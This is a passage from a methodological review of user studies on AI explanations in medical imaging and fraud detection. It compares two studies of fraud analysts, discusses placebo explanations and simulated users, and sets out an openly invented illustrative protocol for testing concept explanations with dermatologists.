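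In the genomics study, nobody saw the same case twice, so people couldn't rely on memory of their earlier answers. This also meant fewer answers, only 45 per condition in each scenario. For a yes-or-no question with about 80% accuracy, that would be enough to detect a difference of roughly 24 percentage points if the answers were independent.

Having participants read the same case twice is more efficient, but the order of the readings can affect the results. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) found that order affected some of its measures, though not diagnostic accuracy. In one part of the chest x-ray study, radiologists always received the AI's help on their second look at a case, so the study could not separate the effect of the help from the effect of looking again.

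Concept explanations create a further problem because people may learn from them. After a three-week break, readers may have forgotten an x-ray but still remember that an irregular border matters. Das, Chernova and Kim measured this kind of learning by having participants play a game without help, then with explanations, then without help again. Concept explanations improved their unaided play. In a study where half the readers start with concepts, such learning would raise their later unaided scores and make the concepts look less helpful than they are. Comparing these readers with those who started without concepts would help to reveal this.

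Adding cases also does not help if the standard for a correct answer is doubtful. The chest x-ray study measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five expert radiologists. If a concept explanation helped a participant notice a real abnormality that the five had missed, the participant's answer would count as a mistake.

A reader study with enough participants and cases may still not show how doctors perform in practice. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six radiology studies with 8 to 22 participants and 27 to 100 cases each. All six contained more abnormal cases than doctors would normally see. Such conditions may change how doctors behave. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers who could recall as many women as they liked for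 further tests recalled between 18.5% and 34%, compared with about 10% at a first screening in Australian practice. They may have expected an unusual number of cancers, they knew that no patient would be affected, and they had no medical histories or earlier images.

*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared nine experienced radiologists' readings of mammograms in the clinic with their later rereadings of the same mammograms in a laboratory. On average, they performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their performance there varied less between radiologists. A reader study of concept explanations could therefore estimate their benefit precisely and still be wrong about its size in practice, because doctors who already perform better may have less to gain.

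## A fraud-detection study repeated under realistic conditions

Two studies of payment fraud allow a rare comparison between an experiment and a more realistic version of it. Both tested feature attributions rather than concept explanations. Feature attributions give each input to a model, such as the time since a customer's last purchase, a score for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. The studies are relevant here because the same three professional fraud analysts did the same job for the same online retailer in both, under different conditions.

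### The first study

The retailer's model gives every transaction a risk score. The system automatically approves low-risk transactions and declines high-risk ones, and analysts review those in between. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, took 1,300 past transactions from this uncertain middle band, selected so that about half were fraudulent.

The analysts accepted or rejected the transactions in three stages. They saw only the transaction data in the first stage. The second added the model's score, and the third added an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if away from it. The researchers compared three ways of calculating the contributions. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions around a single case, SHAP divides the prediction among the features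 using a formula from game theory, and TreeInterpreter follows the case through the model's decision trees.

| What the analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Frauds rejected | Legitimate transactions rejected | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| The same with LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
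| The same with SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

Jesus and colleagues report in their abstract that all three methods improved accuracy over the score alone. The gains were 5.5 to 8.7 points, but they were not significant, even at the researchers' lenient 10% level. The drop in accuracy when analysts first saw the score was significant at that level (p = 0.08), but would not have been at the usual 5%.

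Part of that drop came from a higher share of fraud in the second stage's sample. The published percentages imply that 46% of the transactions in the first stage were fraudulent, against 53% in the second. The analysts missed most frauds, so a higher share of fraud lowered their accuracy. If half the transactions in each stage had been fraudulent, accuracy would have fallen by about 7 points instead of 11.

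### What the second study changed

In 2024, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues published a second experiment, closer to the analysts' daily work, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. It used transactions the analysts had not seen in the first experiment.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | About 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
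| Analysts' choices | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy and error rates | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Explanations | LIME, SHAP, TreeInterpreter | The same three, plus random and irrelevant ones |
| Questionnaire | Only with explanations | In every condition |

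### How the share of fraud changes the results

Testing people on a sample with too much fraud makes their rejections look more reliable than they would be at work. Precision is the share of rejected transactions that really are fraudulent. If fraud makes up a share π of all transactions, and people reject a share t of the frauds and a share f of the legitimate transactions, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

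In the second study, analysts who saw the data and score rejected 49.3% of fraudulent transactions and 12% of legitimate ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 transactions.

| | 15% fraud | 50% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds rejected | 74 | 247 |
| Legitimate transactions rejected | 102 | 60 |
| Precision | 42% | 80% |

A manager who tested the analysts on a sample that was half fraud would expect one in five of the customers they turned away to be honest, but at the real fraud rate, nearly three in five would be.

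The same arithmetic applies to studies of concept explanations. In the skin study by Furby and colleagues, half the images showed melanomas. Clinicians correctly identified 88.3% of the melanomas and 68.3% of the harmless growths, so about 74% of their melanoma diagnoses were correct. If only one in 20 growths were a melanoma and the clinicians' error rates stayed the same, about 13% of their melanoma diagnoses would be correct.

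These calculations assume that people make errors at the same rates whatever the mix of cases, which may not be true. When the analysts had only the transaction data, they rejected about 25% of transactions in the first study and 22% in the second, even though fraud was three times as common in the first. They may have kept to a rejection rate familiar from work, which would help explain why they missed almost two-thirds of the frauds in the first study. The option to escalate makes the comparison between the studies inexact.

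Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. Someone who approved everything in a sample with 15% fraud would score 85%, more than the analysts achieved in any condition of the second study.

### Counting the cost of each mistake

Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. They assumed that a legitimate customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one. Approving a legitimate $100 transaction therefore earns $400 in the long run. Rejecting it carries a 50% chance of losing the current sale and a 10% chance of losing the future ones, an expected loss of $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 transaction costs $300, including fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. With these values, the measure is

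regret = (0.8 × L + 3 × F) / (4 × V)

where L is the value of the legitimate transactions rejected, F the value of the frauds approved and V the value of all legitimate transactions. A missed fraud costs almost four times as much as a wrongly rejected transaction of the same value.

Amarasinghe and colleagues chose the weights after the experiment, based on their data and on discussions with the analysts. Choosing weights so late could let researchers favour a convenient result, but the study's conclusions held when the team varied the weights.

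### Faster with the score, slower with explanations

| What the analysts saw | Mean time | Accuracy | Frauds rejected | Escalated | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| The same with SHAP | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
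| The same with LIME | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| The same with random explanations | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| The same with irrelevant explanations | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 9.7% |

The score reduced the mean decision time from 79 to 51 seconds. These times include a 600-second penalty for every escalated transaction, to represent the senior analyst's work. Subtracting the penalty leaves about 44 seconds without the score and 38 with it. Analysts therefore reviewed each transaction about 6 seconds faster on average, and most of the saving was senior analysts' time, because fewer transactions were escalated.

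The score also raised accuracy significantly (p = 0.03) but did not appreciably improve regret. It mainly reduced the share of legitimate transactions that analysts rejected, from 18.7% to 12%, while they missed about as many frauds as before. Accuracy and regret were calculated from the same decisions, so the choice of measure alone changed the conclusion about whether the score helped.

Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve accuracy, regret or the escalation rate. Decisions took significantly longer with SHAP (by about 16 seconds) and TreeInterpreter (by about 14 seconds). Part of SHAP's increase came from its escalation rate, which was one percentage point higher than with the score alone. That is about five transactions out of 500, and it added 6 seconds to the mean decision time.

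The results are weaker evidence that explanations have no effect at all. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition contained about 75 frauds, half as many as in a group of 300 in the first study. Even with larger samples, using the real rate made it harder to measure how well analysts caught fraud. The share of frauds they rejected was about ten percentage points lower with the three real explanations than with the score alone. With so few frauds, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a true drop of that size would be expensive.

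Analysts still became more confident. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score, and real explanations raised this by more than another ten percentage points. Anyone relying on the questionnaire would have recommended the explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) similarly found that experts scoring sleep recordings trusted an AI with explanations slightly more than their own manual scoring. They included one participant whose poor results suggested that this trust was misplaced.

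### Explanations with nothing useful in them

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. It lets researchers check whether an effect comes from an explanation's content or merely from its presence. As placebos, Amarasinghe and colleagues used random explanations, which listed randomly chosen features, and irrelevant explanations, which listed details such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of an internet address.

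The analysts made about equally good decisions with placebos and real explanations, but they reported less confidence with the placebos. They also rated the available information as worse with placebos than with no explanation, although they could see the same data and score in both cases. The analysts evidently valued something in the real explanations, but it did not measurably improve their decisions.

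Lay people may be easier to satisfy. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested a nutrition app on 30 people and found similar levels of trust with placebo and real explanations, though such a small study could have missed a considerable difference. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen asked 189 people recruited through Prolific to choose the best age for claiming US retirement benefits. Participants who had practised with real explanations made smaller errors on new cases than those who had practised with placebos (p = 0.0025), yet the two groups found their explanations equally satisfying.

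The wording of a placebo probably matters as much as the user's expertise. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an earlier chess experiment in which one placebo was "This move is the most advantageous", which is true but adds nothing to a recommendation. A fraud analyst, by contrast, can see at once that the seconds in a timestamp are useless. Unhelpful explanations can even make a system seem worse than it is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

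### Why the two studies disagree

The first study found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as finding one, which is partly why they call their own conclusion "drastically different". Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, cite the same study as evidence against explanations because accuracy was lower with LIME and SHAP than with the data alone, but that difference was not significant either. The first study was inconclusive about whether explanations improve accuracy over a score, and the second found no sign of a benefit, so the two studies disagree less than either description suggests.

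The effect of the score is harder to reconcile, since accuracy fell in the first study and rose in the second. The arithmetic effect of the studies' different shares of fraud cannot explain this. The table shows accuracy recalculated from each study's error rates at both shares of fraud, averaged over the three real explanation methods.

| Error rates from | Share of fraud | Data | Data and score | With explanations |
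|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 50% | 60% | 53% | 58% |
| First study | 15% | 77% | 72% | 79% |
| Second study | 50% | 65% | 69% | 64% |
| Second study | 15% | 76% | 82% | 82% |

The score lowers accuracy with the first study's error rates and raises it with the second's, whichever share of fraud is used. The new measure can't explain the reversal either, because the table uses accuracy throughout. Either the analysts responded differently or chance produced part of the difference. The analysts might have responded to the rarer fraud, used the escalation option for cases they would otherwise have got wrong, or learned from taking part in the first study. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed these conditions together, so the results can't be used to separate their effects.

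The order of the conditions adds another uncertainty. In both studies, the analysts worked first with the data, then with the score and finally with explanations. Practice could account for some of the time the score appeared to save, and fatigue for some of the time explanations appeared to add. In the second study, SHAP was the first explanation method and the placebos came last. The researchers point out that analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by then. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes a study in which 24 participants, half of them security analysts, used four kinds of explanation in rotated orders, so that practice would affect each kind about equally.

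With only three analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues could not assign different people to different conditions, so they randomly assigned transactions instead. The changes in decision time remained when they adjusted for differences between the analysts. This supports the result for this retailer, which had only these three analysts available. The adjustment does not correct for the order of the conditions, and three people are too few to represent fraud analysts elsewhere.

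Even the second study did not fully reproduce the analysts' working conditions. The analysts told the researchers that they normally learn from continual feedback, which the experiment did not provide. They also judged past transactions, so their mistakes cost the retailer nothing.

### What carries over to concept explanations

A study of concept explanations can also mislead if it uses an unrealistic mix of cases, treats unequal mistakes as equal or relies on confidence. Placebos would be useful too. In the sparrow experiment by Bogani and colleagues, one group could have seen concept boxes copied from a different photograph with the same predicted label. If that group had done as well as people who saw the correct boxes, the content of the boxes could hardly have been what helped.

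A realistic setting cannot replace such comparisons. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a money-laundering detector that three full-time analysts used in their actual work for a month. The share of alerts that proved justified rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, and the analysts said that written explanations made alerts easier to assess. But the detector and the explanations changed together, so the increase does not show that the explanations helped.

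The finding that explanations did not help fraud analysts carries over much less well to concept explanations. Feature attributions mostly point to data that the analysts can already see, while a concept can be an interpretation of that data. Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability*, contrast the concept "Suspicious payment" with the feature "MCC=7801", a code for a type of merchant. The attribution methods were also applied to an already trained model and often gave different explanations. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of the features they listed for the same transactions. A CBM's concepts determine its label, and users can correct them, whereas the fraud analysts could not correct the feature attributions.

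After the second study, the analysts asked for explanations that directed them to the relevant part of the screen, and concepts might also help with this. Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, had already built a model with concepts such as "suspicious billing shipping", meant to draw attention to a customer's addresses. They left its effect on users to future work, and the model was not yet reliable enough to help them. It learned its concepts mainly from labels generated by an older set of rules. Its average AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.84 on such labels but 0.54 on labels from three fraud experts, rising to 0.61 after further training on the experts' labels. For "good customer history", the AUC after that training was only 0.33, so the model tended to give higher scores to customers whom the experts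 had not credited with a good history.

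## Proposals for more realistic studies

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) proposed four requirements for showing that an explanation is useful in practice, and they later designed their fraud experiment around these requirements. Each requirement removes a common weakness of user studies but also has a drawback.

| Requirement | What it prevents | What it costs |
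|---|---|---|
| A real task, with measures that match its goals | Success at something nobody does at work | Agreement with the organisation on how bad each mistake is |
| Real data | Results that hold only for tidy or hand-picked cases | Access to confidential records with known outcomes |
| Real users | Conclusions about experts drawn from people without their knowledge | Experts' working time |
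| An analysis that isolates what the explanation adds | Credit to the explanation for gains that came from the AI's prediction | Extra conditions, and so more participants or cases |

A study can meet the first three requirements and still fail the fourth. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which five anaesthetists used data from past operations to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with an AI that explained its predictions than alone. But none of them saw the predictions without the explanations, so the experiment supports the AI but doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

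Even a study that meets all four requirements does not fully recreate a workplace. One fraud analyst found the experiment much less stressful than normal work because there were fewer transactions to review in the time available. At least some analysts double-checked the explanations more carefully than they might have at work, which may have exaggerated how much the explanations slowed them down. At work, managers also tell analysts what to prioritise, and the priorities change with the client and the season. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest reminding participants to work as usual. They also suggest a practice period with each kind of support, then a performance review, before measuring differences.

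### Screening explanations with simulated users

Because experts' time is scarce, some researchers first use tests that don't need experts to choose what to show them. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recommend moving from automatic measures to simulated users, then to lay people doing a proxy task, and finally to the intended users doing the real one.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced the simulated users in this sequence. Each is a machine-learning model trained to predict the correct answer from the information a participant would see. If it does no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation probably adds little information for that task. A good score shows only that useful information is present, because the model does not imitate how people think.

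In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared this method's results with those from the fraud analysts. They trained each simulated user on 1,000 transactions and tested it on another 500. The table shows regret (lost revenue).

| Information | Simulated users | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Data and score | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
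| The same with SHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| The same with LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

Neither the simulated users nor the analysts did significantly better with explanations, and Martin and colleagues count this as initial evidence for the method. The evidence is weak, because two imprecise experiments can easily both miss an effect. The 90% confidence interval for the simulated user without explanations ran from 4.7% to 12.7%, which includes the estimates for all three explanations. The simulated users also predicted the analysts' individual decisions no better than the fraud model's own score did. A stronger test would use an explanation that is known to help people and check whether it also helps the simulated users.

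*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* uses simulation to choose properties of explanations instead of particular methods. The study compared three properties of feature attributions: faithfulness (how closely the explanation matches the model's behaviour), sparsity (how few features it mentions) and robustness (how little it changes between similar cases). The researchers generated explanations with different combinations of these properties and gave them to simulated users. Each simulated user was a decision tree with at most two successive splits, trained on ten examples, about as many as a person might study in one sitting.

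The researchers simulated 18 combinations of task, AI model and type of user, and chose four in which the explanations made a clear difference. The simulations predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. To test these predictions on people, the researchers recruited 287 participants through Prolific, of whom 156 passed comprehension checks. Participants made decisions about imaginary alien patients, with the explanations presented as advice from an "alien researcher". They studied ten examples, then answered 30 questions. The median group size was ten people.

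Seven of the 17 predicted differences were significant among all participants, and none was significant in the opposite direction. For instance, faithful explanations worked best for checking whether a decision had relied on a forbidden feature. Among the top-scoring half of each group, 13 of the 17 predictions held.

The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers selected the top half by score, the same outcome they were comparing, which left about five people per group. It mostly describes people who had worked out how to use the explanations, but a hospital needs to know how all its doctors will perform. On the other hand, groups of ten are small enough to miss real differences, so the ten unconfirmed predictions may not all be wrong. The researchers had also chosen models and questions likely to reveal differences, and aliens were useful because nobody knew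 anything about them, whereas dermatologists know a great deal about moles.

Both checks used simple models as simulated users. Language models could handle many tasks without separate training, but the Sim2Real researchers caution that using these models introduces hidden assumptions about what people can remember and learn.

Simulation would also need adapting for concept bottleneck models. Without the photograph, a simulated user that receives only the label and the list of concepts cannot detect that the model has wrongly identified stripes on a plain bird. It would therefore miss the main benefit interventions are supposed to bring. Providing the photograph would solve this, but the simulated user would then need to recognise each concept as a person would, including making the same mistakes.

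### A proxy task designed with an expert

Another way to save experts' time is to have one of them help design a task for lay people. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this for scientific peer review, in which senior reviewers assign each submitted paper to suitable referees. A matching model scores how closely each candidate's past work resembles the paper. Nihar Shah, who studies peer review, helped design a substitute task in which people matched a short summary to one of three news articles.

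The 271 crowdworkers each answered four easy questions and 12 hard ones, with up to three minutes per question. On the hard questions, the three articles covered the same topic and differed only in details. Everyone saw the model's scores, and four of the five groups also saw highlighted text. SHAP highlighted words that had affected the model's score, and BERTSum highlighted sentences that summarised the article. Two methods that the researchers designed for the task highlighted sentences resembling those in the summary. The table leaves out one of these two methods, which also improved accuracy.

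| Support | Accuracy on hard questions | Mean time on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 46.6% | 41.7 s |
| SHAP | 35.2% | Less than with scores alone |
| BERTSum | 36.7% | 48.9 s |
| Sentences similar in meaning | 58.6% | 32.9 s |

SHAP and BERTSum significantly lowered accuracy, almost to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Always choosing the article with the highest score would also have given 33.3%, so participants may have been guessing or following the model. Most people in every group still said the highlights were helpful. Chen and Talwalkar describe these participants as more confident, but the questionnaire asked about helpfulness, and someone can find a highlight helpful and still be unsure of the answer.

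The success of the purpose-built highlights may not carry over to peer review. The researchers had added details to the summaries that only the correct article contained, so that each summary would have one right match. Their method looks for a match to every sentence of the summary, which makes it ideally suited to finding such details. Choosing a referee rarely depends on one matching sentence, and a good referee may describe the same idea in different words. The harm from SHAP and BERTSum is a useful warning, but the researchers would need to test their own method with people who assign referees. Chen and Talwalkar say they plan more realistic tests.

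In a similar task for concept explanations, lay people might sort photographs of skin using concepts chosen by a dermatologist. The dermatologist could make sure the photographs included realistic difficulties, such as hair covering part of a mole. But the participants still couldn't use a specialist's knowledge to reject a misleading concept.

### Guidelines for better studies

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers with user studies and turns their best practices into a guide. It advises researchers to include a group without explanations, choose a task close to the real one and, before collecting data, publicly register their hypotheses, measures, sample size and rules for excluding participants. Readers can then tell whether researchers planned an exclusion or chose it after seeing the results.

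Researchers should recruit people with the same background as the intended users, follow a script and vary the order of conditions. Afterwards, they should check whether what participants said about the system agrees with what they did, and report how they recruited participants and assigned them to conditions. Most of this requires few resources, apart from recruiting the right people.

Rong and colleagues recommend that people doing a proxy task have some background knowledge, but not enough to bias their judgement. This recommendation needs care in medicine, because a dermatologist's knowledge is part of the decision the explanation is meant to support. A study that excludes that knowledge tests a different situation.

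Rong and colleagues also recommend checking that an explanation is faithful to the model before showing it to anyone, because a study of an unfaithful explanation may measure only a placebo effect. For a CBM, this means checking that each concept value responds to the right part of the image.

Guidelines have little effect if researchers gain nothing by following them. Pičulin and colleagues also found that most user studies lacked placebo explanations and were hard to reproduce. They call for higher methodological standards, and they want the AI community to value good user studies more and rely less on tests without people. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) describes how researchers tend to reuse questionable study designs from earlier papers. Reusing a design saves time and makes a paper easier to defend, but it also repeats any faults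 in the original study.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that the field has developed methods faster than the definitions and tests needed to judge them. They had a language model answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing new methods and 11% as including user studies. Concept explanations were the most common topic, at 31%. Of the 25 answers the researchers checked, 88% matched their own, so the 77% is probably about right, but a 12% error rate could badly distort a figure as small as 11%.

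They also surveyed 34 people with experience of explanation methods, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The paper proposes that researchers ask five questions about their work:

- Does it define precisely what the explanation is for?
- Could an experiment prove its claims wrong?
- Does it test whether the explanation reflects the model?
- Does it have a clear use in the real world?
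- Has anyone tested it in that setting with the intended users?

In a companion post, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) describes these as aims for the field and admits that the team's own papers don't always meet them. The exception is the second question, where Srinivas advises researchers to consider removing claims that no experiment could easily refute. "Concepts help doctors trust AI" is such a claim, but an experiment could easily test whether dermatologists miss fewer melanomas with these concepts than with the label alone.

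One objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, because its predictions became measurably better, and explanation research has none. This reply is convincing as a description of current practice. For decision support, however, researchers could already measure whether people decide better with the explanation than with the label alone, though few do.

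Moshkovitz and colleagues would keep automatic measures, but they propose using one only after experiments have shown that it predicts people's performance on a particular task. For instance, a measure of how accurately a model detects skin concepts would qualify if dermatologists consistently made better decisions with higher-scoring models. Later comparisons could then use the measure alone, but someone would first have to run the expensive studies with dermatologists.

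### An illustrative protocol for skin specialists

The following illustrative plan combines these proposals in a study of a CBM that helps dermatologists decide whether to remove a growth. Nobody has run the study, and all the numbers are invented.

Fifty dermatologists from four hospitals judge 1,000 past cases in ten weekly sessions. The cases are consecutive patients from the hospitals' records, so about 5% of the growths are melanomas, the assumed natural rate, and some of the photographs are poor. Doctors also see the patient's age and medical history. The correct answers come from laboratory results or, for growths that nobody removed, from long enough follow-up.

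In the first session, everyone works unaided. The researchers then randomly assign ten doctors to each of five conditions for eight sessions.

| Condition | Comparison it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Unaided | – |
| Label only | With unaided doctors: what the AI's prediction adds |
| Label with concepts | With label only: what the concepts add |
| Label with concepts that doctors can change | With fixed concepts: what interventions add |
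| Label with placebo concepts | With real concepts: whether their content matters |

The placebo concepts come from a different patient for whom the model predicted the same label. Some will be visibly wrong, which may make doctors trust the whole system less. Doctors might then do better with real concepts than with placebos only because the placebos did harm, so the researchers would also need to compare the real concepts with the label alone. All five groups receive the same introduction to the concepts, so that the instructions don't give any group an advantage.

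After each session, doctors learn the final diagnosis of the growths they chose to remove, much as they would in a clinic. They stay in the same condition for 800 cases, long enough to form habits. Comparing the early sessions with the later ones would show whether doctors stop checking the concepts. In the last session, everyone works without the AI again, which would show whether using it has improved or weakened their own skills.

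The researchers also decide before the study how to weigh the two kinds of mistake. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper its author wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, recommends designing and evaluating explanations for a specific purpose, which statistical decision theory can express formally. Here, that means assigning each outcome a number for how bad it is. The table compares two imaginary versions of the system on 1,000 growths, 50 of them melanomas.

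| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed | 5 | 7 |
| Harmless growths removed | 190 | 133 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Total cost if a missed melanoma is as bad as 20 unnecessary removals | 290 | 273 |
| Total cost if it is as bad as 50 | 440 | 483 |

Version B is more accurate, but it is the better choice only if a missed melanoma is less than 28.5 times as bad as an unnecessary removal. Doctors and patients may disagree about how much worse a missed melanoma is, so the researchers should agree on a main value with both groups in advance and also report the results for a range of other values.

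Finally, before seeing the results, the researchers write down whom they will cover. The statement might read: "These results apply to dermatologists in four teaching hospitals who used this version of the model to judge photographs of single growths. They do not cover family doctors, in-person examinations or clinics where melanoma is much more or less common." It should also describe the patients' range of skin tones, since a model may detect a concept less reliably on skin unlike that in its training data.

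### Objections to realistic studies

Expert time is the most obvious obstacle. At 30 seconds per case, the illustrative study would take about 417 hours of dermatologists' time. Even then, it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more between the shares of melanomas that two groups catch. This assumes that doctors catch about 85% of melanomas and that answers from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.05. Having every doctor work in all five conditions would reduce the smallest detectable difference to about 7 points, but each doctor would then judge only 160 cases per condition, which leaves little time for habits to form. Researchers may therefore need one study to measure the initial benefit precisely and another to see whether it lasts.

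Researchers could also save time by running the study in stages. If doctors do no better with concepts than with the label alone, and the result is precise enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit, there is little reason to spend 80 hours of specialists' time on a placebo group.

Testing on live cases raises ethical problems because a misleading explanation could harm a patient. Using past cases avoids this but also removes the consequences that may make doctors careful. In a later trial in a clinic, doctors could record their own decision before seeing the AI's output, and a second dermatologist could review any case in which the AI persuaded them to leave a growth alone. These safeguards would change how doctors use the system, so the trial would measure supervised use. Placebo concepts should not be used in the clinic, because researchers would knowingly be showing doctors false findings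 about real patients.

Realistic studies can keep much of the control that some researchers worry about losing. Researchers can randomly assign real doctors to conditions as easily as crowdworkers, and can avoid the main difficulty in comparing the two fraud studies by varying one feature at a time. But they cannot keep workplace conditions constant. If managers change the priorities halfway through, as the fraud analysts' managers often do, researchers have to record the change and check whether it affected all conditions equally.

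Results from one site, such as the fraud team's, may also not hold elsewhere. This matters less if the study is meant to inform a local decision. A hospital considering a diagnostic system has more use for results from its own doctors than for an average over hospitals with different patients. For broader claims, researchers could repeat the same protocol at sites chosen to differ, such as a specialist cancer centre and a rural clinic, since four similar teaching hospitals would add participants but not much variety.

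### When a simple study should come first

It is better to start with a simple study when its result could save experts from taking part in a pointless one. If the model detects most concepts no better than chance, an automatic test will reveal this without participants. If people think a grey box means "not checked" when it means "absent", 20 crowdworkers can expose the problem in an afternoon. Kim, Chen and colleagues recommend their matching task as a "first-pass test" in this sense.

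Lay people can show that a layout is confusing, but they are poor judges of whether "atypical pigment network" is a better concept than "uneven colour". Rong and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations improved novices' performance but worsened experts'. Choosing the explanation that helps novices most could therefore eliminate the one that specialists need.

Researchers can limit this risk by deciding beforehand what result would rule a design out. A large failure with an obvious cause, such as most people misreading the display, justifies dropping or repairing a design before any doctor sees it. If lay people are only slightly more accurate with one design than with another, both should go on to the specialists.
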